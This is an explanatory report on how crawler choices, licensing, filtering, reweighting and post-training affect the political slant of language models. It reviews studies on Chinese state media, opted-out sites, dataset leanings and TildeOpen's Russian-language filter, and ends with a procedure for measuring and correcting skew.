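AI companies could have removed state-coordinated media from their data before training, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised any of it. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

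The models had probably seen the state phrases in training, rather than guessing the endings because official Chinese is formulaic. The state phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones. In CulturaX, 6% of the state openings had only one continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The phrases could have come from a company's own crawler or a purchased archive as easily as from Common Crawl.

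The researchers later repeated the test on models from 2026. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their companion website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test, because the newer models received clearer instructions and could write four times as much.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents, producing three versions of the model:

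- news that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX

They then used the same English examples to teach each version to answer questions, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model without the extra Chinese text. If the two models did not differ, this would be the case 50% of the time.

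After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also raised the rate, but by less. A model might become more favourable to China just from training on more Chinese text, but this difference suggests that the government's scripts had an effect beyond that of other Chinese news on similar topics.

After 64,000 training examples, the researchers asked each version whether China is an autocracy. The scripted-news version answered that China is a democracy, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still called it an autocracy. Other answers differed less. All the versions answered that local elections in China are fair, at least to some extent, and the one trained on ordinary web pages wrongly described a multi-party system.

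The effect spread to other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. It also appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment can't show how much a skewed crawl would matter, because the change it tested was so extreme. All the added political text came from one source, and the model was trained on it last. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that recent documents have more influence. Changes in a real crawl are usually much smaller. FineWeb's hyperpartisan share, for example, rose only about three percentage points over five years.

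*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that partisan text can shift a model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper among several attempts to steer models politically and says such attempts can change them only slightly.

### The same question in two languages

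Outsiders can't retrain commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect in the models' answers. A model's answer tends to draw more on text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media had influenced a model, the model's answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated each pair into one language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

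The researchers then used AI models as judges, which allowed them to test more systems.

| Model | Answer in Chinese more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company, the larger model had the bigger gap. The pattern also held for questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers estimated that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in their ChatGPT sample concerned Chinese politics, and about half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay.

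A gap between languages could arise without state media, because people everywhere might write more warmly about their own country in their own language. To test this, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language. They asked four models roughly 134 political questions per country, in English and in the local language.

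The less press freedom a country had, the more answers in the local language favoured its government compared with answers in English. In the freest countries, answers in the local language were about as favourable as the English ones, or less so, so general warmth towards one's own country can't explain the pattern. The trend also didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it can't be explained by some languages making every answer sound more positive.

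The comparison is still only a correlation across 37 countries, and press freedom goes together with wealth and other differences that could affect what people publish. It also can't show whether the skew comes from crawling or from what is on the web, because answers would favour a government if it had silenced its critics or if crawlers had missed the sites where those critics published freely.

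The models tested in the paper were largely obsolete by the time it appeared, so the researchers reran the tests. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also held.

The newer tests leave out every question that a model refused to answer in either language. In the original tests, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, which could have created a gap by itself. Leaving refusals out solves that problem but also removes many of the most sensitive questions. In the Chinese and English test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language.

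A model can be biased even if its answers differ little between languages. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. It was the most favourable to China of the models compared in each language.

The six studies show what can happen when a certain kind of text is plentiful on the web and in corpora, but none of them varied how a crawler worked. Waight and colleagues suggest that state media get into training data partly because they rarely use paywalls. This explanation fits the evidence on blocking, but they didn't test it. They also have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models this way.

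### Training without the sites that opted out

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* comes closer to testing a crawler rule. Fan and colleagues trained small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on unmodified FineWeb-Edu and another on a version without the 8% of tokens from pages that had opted out, filtered much like Apertus's data. They call the difference in test results the data compliance gap.

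On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without the opted-out pages averaged 42.8%. The researchers then also removed 1,158 news sites, to simulate a future in which all news publishers opt out. This cut the corpus by about another 4%, and the model trained on the remaining pages averaged 42.6%.

These averages are noisy. On Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the model trained without the opted-out pages happened to score five points higher. Without that test, the order reverses, and the model trained on everything averages 41.4% to the other's 41.1%. Some tests were also too hard to reveal a loss. On CommonsenseQA, which has five answer choices per question, all three models scored about 20%, no better than guessing.

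In more specialised tests, the model trained without the opted-out pages was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at recognising facts that someone had altered to fool it. Fan and colleagues think that newspaper articles may help models recognise altered facts.

Adding opted-out medical pages back near the end of a much longer training run raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding opted-out news pages had little effect on most tests.

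Fan and colleagues attribute the small effect of removing news to republication. Other sites reprint, quote and summarise newspaper articles, so a model can learn the facts without training on the newspaper's own pages. Before the filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* article, and 0.267% still did afterwards. Republication doesn't fully replace the original articles, though, and the score on questions about specific *Times* articles fell from 28.9% to 27.5%.

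Republication preserves facts better than viewpoints. A partisan blog may copy a newspaper's figures on immigration but add its own interpretation. A model trained on the blog could do as well on a factual test as one trained on the newspaper, and still describe immigration differently. Even the political test that Fan and colleagues used, based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, measures whether a model can judge the truth of political claims, not which policies or parties its answers favour.

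The filtering lowered the share of news articles in the corpus and raised the share of personal blogs. This could affect how a model writes about politics without lowering its test scores. The results are good news for developers who want to respect robots.txt, but Fan and colleagues didn't check whether the filtering changed the viewpoints models express.

### Political text before and after post-training

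Ceron and colleagues directly measured the political leaning of the training data for three families of open models. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents per dataset and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Used for | Left- or right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
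| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon2 | 4.5% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 6.2% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.3% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. This doesn't show that the crawl was skewed, because nobody knows the ratio on the web as a whole.

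The exact ratios are also uncertain. On news articles labelled by people, the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance could be larger. It could also be smaller, because about 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral, and if the classifier mislabelled even 1% of those documents as left-leaning, they would make up almost a quarter of the left-leaning total. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in the three pretraining datasets where this was possible, which makes the direction of the skew more credible.

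To see whether the models matched their data, Ceron and colleagues asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, such as a proposal for free childcare. They grouped the statements into eight policy issues and scored each model from −1 to 1 on each issue. They scored the documents similarly, by comparing how many supported and how many opposed each policy.

The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For example, the views in both the training data and the models' output mostly favoured environmental protection and social welfare and opposed restrictions on migration. Xu and colleagues (2025), whom Ceron and colleagues cite, found a similar relationship for issues that had reached the US Supreme Court.

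The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only eight issues and the pretraining datasets closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.92 with its own dataset, it must correlate at 0.77 or more with any dataset that correlates at 0.96 with that one, even if it wasn't trained on it. The study therefore can't show that a model's views came from its particular training data. Ceron and colleagues also say that their results don't establish cause.

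The resemblance between datasets could hide a skew. The researchers chose datasets that don't overlap in their components, but all three model families learned at least partly from Common Crawl. If its crawler had favoured one political side, every dataset could share the bias.

Only OLMo 3 had public data for both pretraining and post-training. Before post-training, it already leaned the same way as the finished model on most issues. Post-training reinforced this leaning, and the model's positions became clearer. The post-training data contained less political content than the pretraining data, but that content was more one-sided. The comparison is imperfect because models often give inconsistent answers before they learn to follow instructions.

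Post-training can weaken the effect of skewed training data. When Waight and colleagues used Chinese examples instead of English ones to teach their Llama models to answer questions, the scripted news influenced the models less. A company could also hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers, though the English answers might have their own slant.

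Refusals also affect what models say. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'…*, reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, while Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia. These models probably learned from much of the same web text, so the differences suggest that companies' later choices matter a great deal.

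### The missing experiment

None of these studies both changed a crawler setting and tested political answers.

| Study | What differed between the models | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues, Llama experiment | The Chinese text added to pretraining | Attitudes to governments |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether training included opted-out sites | Knowledge and reasoning |
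| Yu and colleagues, Craw4LLM | How a simulated crawler chose pages | Reading comprehension and general knowledge |
| Ceron and colleagues | Many things at once | Policy positions |

A direct test would compare models trained on two crawls that differ in one setting, such as whether the crawler obeys robots.txt or how many pages it takes from high-ranking sites. The crawls would cover the same period and start from the same addresses. Researchers would filter both the same way, take the same number of tokens from each and train otherwise identical models. They would then ask the models questions in several languages about contested topics, such as immigration or the status of Crimea, before and after identical post-training.

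Researchers can simulate a stricter crawling rule without a new crawl by deleting pages from an existing archive, as Fan and colleagues did with robots.txt. A good start would be to ask models like theirs political questions. Testing JavaScript rendering or a different language header would require a new crawl, because the missing text isn't in the archive.

Changing one crawler setting is likely to have a small effect, so detecting it would take many questions. If the change made one model give the more right-leaning answer of the pair 53% of the time instead of 50%, researchers would need about 2,200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 144 questions, the number Waight and colleagues asked about China, researchers could reliably detect only a shift of about 12 percentage points or more. They would also need to train several models on each crawl, because two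 models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

Small models are affordable to train repeatedly but often give unusable answers to political questions, as Pythia did in Ceron and colleagues' tests. Researchers can instead measure which of two opposing statements a model assigns a higher probability, which works even before post-training.

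## Correcting the mix, and the case against it

Nobody has measured how much a crawler setting changes a model's political answers, but developers still have to choose a mix of text. They can intervene at many points, from the crawler's starting addresses to the last stage of training. Changes to the crawl and deals with publishers bring in new text. Once the text is collected, developers can only repeat or discard parts of it, or change the model's answers through further training.

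### Changing the crawl

Adding seed URLs is the cheapest correction and mostly takes people's time, as in the Web Languages project. It lets the crawler reach sites it has never found, but not a newspaper that bans it or sends it an empty page. Links also still influence how many of a new site's pages the crawler collects.

Raising some sites' page budgets leaves fewer pages for others. The August 2026 crawl missed about 86.6 million of the domains in Common Crawl's web graph. Reserving one page for each of them would use 4% of the crawl, and reserving ten would use 40%. Many of those pages would go to dead or worthless sites. A guaranteed minimum also rewards anyone who spreads text over thousands of domains, as link spammers already do. Raising budgets only for selected sites avoids this, but somebody has to select them. Craw4LLM uses a classifier to make that choice, so the result depends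 on whoever trained the classifier.

Rendering every page would take a lot of compute, but a crawler could render only sites whose stored pages contain almost no text. At 0.9 core-seconds per page, ten million pages would take at least 2,500 core-hours, or about a week on a 16-core server. Rendering recovers articles that scripts load, but not articles behind a ban or a CAPTCHA. It can also lose text, because some scripts hide articles from non-subscribers.

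### Licensing refused text

Licensing can recover text from publishers that ban crawlers, with their consent. Besides the price, its main drawback is that only the buyer gets the text. In 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while banning others by name. OpenAI could therefore collect text from a politically varied group of newspapers that many of its competitors could not.

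Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, warn that exclusive licensing agreements restrict access to data, and that publishers are most likely to withhold the most valuable content. They work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, two groups that campaign for open access to information. Licensing also favours publishers with lawyers and large archives, so a volunteer-run newspaper in a language with few speakers is unlikely to receive an offer.

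### Reweighting a corpus

Reweighting changes how often each group's text appears in training. Suppose a developer wants a larger share of its news text to come from politically balanced outlets. Each group's weight is its target share divided by its current share.

| Outlets | Current share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60% | 80% | 1.33 |
| Left-wing | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |
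| Right-wing | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |

The developer can keep the total at 100 billion tokens by using a third of the balanced text twice and dropping half of the partisan text. Or they can avoid repetition by cutting each partisan group to 7.5 billion tokens, which reduces the corpus to 75 billion.

Uneven weights make a sample less informative, because the result depends more heavily on part of it. Survey researchers express this as an effective sample size, the size of an evenly weighted sample that would be equally precise. As a fraction of the original sample, it is:

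1 / sum of (target share² / current share)

Here that is 1 / (0.80²/0.60 + 0.10²/0.20 + 0.10²/0.20), or about 86%. This is only a rough guide for language models, because the formula treats every article as independent evidence, but articles from one newspaper have a lot in common.

Weights can't restore an outlet that has no pages in the corpus. Its current share is zero, so the formula would divide by zero, and there are no pages to repeat. Grouping outlets by label can hide this problem. If *The New York Times* is missing from the balanced group, a weight of 1.33 increases the share of the remaining balanced outlets but adds nothing from the *Times*.

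The effective sample size of a corpus can also stay high when a small group needs a large weight. In the mid-2025 crawl, for example, returning editorially independent state media to their 2013 share of English pages would require a weight of about 17. The effective sample size of the whole corpus would stay near 97% because the group is so small, but the model would be trained on each surviving page about 17 times.

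### Repeating scarce text

Repeating training data a few times does little harm. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared a model trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens with one trained on a single pass through 178 billion. The first model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, was only 0.5% higher.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, refined this result with small models trained on Common Crawl text. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as the same amount of new text. The average value of the repeats fell to half after four or five passes for models trained on little text for their size, and after about ten for those trained on a lot. Heavy repetition did harm, and about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended up worse.

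Scarce text can be repeated more times if the model also trains on plenty of other text, as it would with a small language. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) report more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, many of them mixing a little German with a lot of English. The best number of passes through the scarce text was as high as 15–20. Loosening a quality filter worked better than repeating a narrow selection. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.33 when the scarce text was the top 10% of documents and 2.80 when it was the top 1%. A developer who wants more text from an underrepresented group should therefore probably accept more of its blogs and local papers before repeating its best-known titles.

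The best number of passes also depends on the kind of text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that about five passes were best for mathematics and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. Text that was easier for the model to predict could be repeated more times. None of these studies tested political commentary, and they all measured prediction rather than the views a model expresses. Repeating one newspaper's articles may teach a model that newspaper's habits very well, but it won't teach the model what the missing newspapers would have written.

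*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a cautious use of repetition in a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde, which covers 34 European languages. The team repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 to 22.9 billion tokens, compared with 397 billion for English. They also gave the languages equal exposure at the beginning and end of training. Editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in TildeOpen's Latvian, compared with about three for the European model EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The test used only a few thousand words per model, and the team lacked the resources to train comparison versions, so it is unclear how much the repetition helped.

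### TildeOpen's filter for Russian text

The TildeOpen team also removed text because of the views it was likely to contain. They believe they were the first to filter training data for state propaganda in this way.

The team first applied lists of banned domains to every language. The lists covered Russian outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network. The team describe this step as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. But the EU measure they cite prohibits broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and training a model isn't obviously either.

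They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western text in the remaining Russian documents, so they added a second filter for Russian only. Software sorted the documents into 200 clusters by which words tended to occur together. The team then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues justify the second filter by pointing to Russian law. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and in 2023 Russia expanded its restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia. They argue that on these topics it mostly reflects a single official view because the law suppresses the alternatives, rather than because society agrees. They contrast this with the other languages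 in the corpus, in which people can publish a range of views.

This is a better reason than disliking the content, since outsiders can check what a law forbids. It also deals with a weakness of domain lists, which miss state media text copied onto other sites, as Waight and colleagues found in Chinese-language data.

The obvious objection is that the developer decides which views count as propaganda. TildeOpen's filter raises another objection because it deleted whole topics instead of judging views, so it could remove an exiled Russian journalist's article against the war along with a ministry's statement supporting it. The reasoning implies that dissenting Russian text is scarce and valuable, which is a reason to find and keep it. The team also didn't apply the legal test to every language. Turkey prosecutes journalists too, for example, but the team didn't run the Turkish text through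 the topic filter.

Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, including public discussion on forums. They didn't test the model for political bias, and they warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda. They document the filter's method and give reasons for using it, but there is no evidence yet that it worked.

### Correcting the model's answers

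Developers can leave the corpus alone and instead change how the model answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, did this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). They gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. One score measured whether the model framed both subjects the same way, and another measured whether its answers were helpful.

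Phan and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, for scoring well on both balance and helpfulness. They needed both scores because a model can look balanced by hedging on everything, which makes it useless, or look helpful by adopting whatever slant the user asks for.

| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
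| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |

The training used only about 1,000 prompts, so this correction is far cheaper than a new crawl. Its main weakness is that it relies on another AI model to define balance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, then rewarded answers that fell midway between them. If Gemini learned from similarly skewed text, its midpoint may be skewed too. An evenly framed answer can also be inaccurate, since the evidence for two opposing positions may differ in strength.

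Ordinary post-training may change much less. For the open model OLMo 3, Ceron and colleagues found that the correlation between the policy positions in the data and the model's was already 0.91 before post-training, and 0.96 after training on example conversations. This result covers only one family of models, whose developers weren't trying to change its politics. Still, training a model's tone can't supply the facts and arguments of newspapers missing from its training data.

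### The case for measuring and correcting

There is reason to measure the skew even without a view of what a fair corpus would look like. A crawler selects pages whether or not anyone studies the selection, and people can't contest choices they don't know about. Baack recommends that Common Crawl document its biases more prominently and create a formal way to request changes to the crawl. Baack also suggests that Common Crawl's terms of use could require AI developers to disclose how they filter the data.

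Spammers and marketers could use detailed measurements to promote their own sites, as marketers already do with Common Crawl's site rankings. Publishing each group's share at each stage of the crawl would help them little, because it wouldn't reveal how to raise a particular site's score.

The case for correcting is more difficult. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti want developers to measure which sites allow crawling and adjust their sampling to keep the corpus representative. The simplest version is to divide 1 by the share of each group that remains open, much as pollsters give extra weight to groups that rarely answer surveys. With the outlet ratings in their study, the weights would be:

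| Outlets | Leave GPTBot some access | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 42.0% | 2.38 |
| Left-leaning | 80.4% | 1.24 |
| Right-leaning | 95.9% | 1.04 |

These weights are low enough that repetition does little harm. The method works only if the outlets that still allow crawlers resemble those that block them, which they probably don't. Newspapers and larger outlets block crawlers more often, so the weights would use small neutral websites to represent national newspapers. That would correct the label count but might not restore the missing viewpoints.

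Weighting sources by accuracy also looks feasible. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Giving these sources a weight of about 1.8 would restore their 2020 share, though they would still supply less than half a percent of the text.

Baack would prefer a crawl that relies less on automation and more on people, perhaps through crowdsourcing, to cover more languages, regions and ideas of what matters on the web. This could bring in new text, which reweighting can't. But volunteers have viewpoints too, and an organised group could flood the project. Baack also proposes dedicated filtering organisations, which would reduce that danger. If several of them published different versions of Common Crawl and kept them up to date, no single group's choices would shape every model.

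### The case against correcting

Common Crawl's director told Baack that changes to a model's behaviour belong "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". This is a good argument against deleting pages from a shared archive, because a historian of propaganda needs the pages that a chatbot developer may want to drop, but a weak one against collecting more, since no user can restore a page that the crawler never fetched. Common Crawl has not followed this principle strictly, having dropped some Arabic domains because GPT-4o had rejected them.

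The director also played down the loss of any single publication. In an interview quoted in *A Profile of Common Crawl*, he told *The Atlantic* that the magazine wasn't a crucial part of the internet, because other people were saying the same things. Fan and colleagues' tests without news sites suggest that this is often true of facts. It is less true of opinions, especially unpopular ones, which fewer people repeat.

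A more serious objection is that equal treatment can promote false claims. Suppose 98% of the pages that discuss whether vaccines cause autism correctly say that they don't. If each side got half of the text, each false page would have about 50 times the influence of an accurate one. Equal shares make more sense for disputes about values, such as how high taxes should be, but many political disputes mix values with facts.

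Critics can also object to who makes the corrections. The News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) cites tax filings to argue that more than 60% of Common Crawl's 2024 donations came from donors with ties to AI companies or data brokers. Such funding would give a publisher or political party a reason to distrust corrections that Common Crawl made on its own authority, though it doesn't show that donors influence the crawl.

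### Consent and representation

The easiest way to fill the gaps left by sites that refuse crawlers would be to ignore the refusals. A developer could use old captures, collect copies from other sites or crawl under a false name, and could argue that this keeps models from relying on partisan and inaccurate sources.

Publishers reject the idea that their text is available unless they object. The News Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, told Common Crawl in April 2026 that copyright holders don't have to opt out. It asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' archived pages on request and prohibit use of the archive for AI. It wrote that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for a response to removal requests. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent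 a cease-and-desist letter in June.

Common Crawl argues that the right to read text should include the right to mine it. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing its opt-out registry because many users of its archive didn't know about publishers' legal refusals. The News Media Alliance objects that the registry is hard to find and lacks an instruction to avoid using the listed publishers' text.

The refusals can affect representation on a large scale. Tobitt reports that a single entry from the News Media Alliance covers more than 900 news websites. The domains in the alliance's letter include those of CNN, the BBC, hundreds of American local papers, the Spanish-language broadcasters Univision and Telemundo, and hunting and gun magazines. If developers honour the list, models will learn less from the local press of many American towns, whose residents had no say in the decision.

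On present evidence, that isn't a good enough reason to override the owners. Doing so would certainly violate their consent, and nobody has tested whether the extra text would change a model's political answers. Developers who want the text can offer to pay for it. They can also give more weight to similar outlets that allow crawling, as long as they disclose that these are substitutes.

### Three aims that need different corrections

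Much of the disagreement about correction comes from differing goals. A developer may want the corpus to match what people publish on the web, to match the views of a population, or to be accurate. In the invented country from the audit example, opposition outlets publish 30% of news pages but supply only 15% of the corpus. If surveys show that 45% of adults support the opposition, a developer would raise the outlets' share to 30% to match the web, or to 45% to match the population.

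| Aim | Opposition's target share | Opposition's weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the web | 30% | 2 | 85% |
| Match the population's views | 45% | 3 | 59% |
| Accuracy | None | Depends on each outlet's record | Varies |

A developer who wants the training data to match the web should repair the crawl first. If the crawler fetched both groups' pages equally well, the opposition's share would rise to 22.5% without any reweighting. The opposition's text would then need a weight of 1.33 instead of 2, and the text added by the repair would be new.

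Reweighting web text to match a population's views is hard, because people who write for the web differ from those who don't. Tripling the weight of opposition newspapers, for example, would amplify their editors' views, and those editors may disagree with many opposition voters. Interviews, transcripts of public meetings or newly commissioned writing would represent those voters better. The developer must also choose which population to match, and the choice isn't obvious for a model with users in 100 countries.

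To make training data more accurate, developers have to check claims and outlets' records, whichever side they support. They can then give more weight to reliable reporting and remove fabricated articles. If one side's outlets are less accurate, this will reduce that side's share of the data. Restoring political balance afterwards will undo some of the gain in accuracy, so developers have to decide in advance which aim takes priority.

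### A decision procedure

Developers can measure the skew in every corpus and correct it only when they can explain the cause and the aim. In practice, that could work as follows:

1. **Measure every time.** Run the stage-by-stage audit on each new corpus, and record refusals separately from technical failures.
2. **State the aim.** Choose between matching the web, matching a named population and accuracy before looking at which side would gain.
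3. **Repair technical failures first.** Add missing sites, render blank pages and request local-language editions. These steps bring in new text and don't require anyone to judge its views.
4. **Respect refusals.** Offer a licence or accept the gap. Don't look for copies elsewhere to get around a ban.
5. **Reweight moderately.** Do this only if the gap persists under different labels and the available outlets are reasonable substitutes for the missing ones. Keep to about four passes through any text unless tests support more.
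6. **Remove text by a published rule.** The rule should apply to every country and language that meets the same test. Have native speakers check a sample of the deleted documents for dissenting views.
7. **Test the result.** Train small models with and without the correction, and ask them political as well as factual questions. Drop a correction that has no measurable benefit.
8. **Publish the choices.** Release the labels, the reference populations, each group's share before and after correction, the weights, the removal rules and the test results. State which refusals the corpus honours and as of what date. Give publishers and readers a way to challenge a decision, and publish the outcome. If the full list of domains is secret, tell any outlet that asks whether its own text is included.
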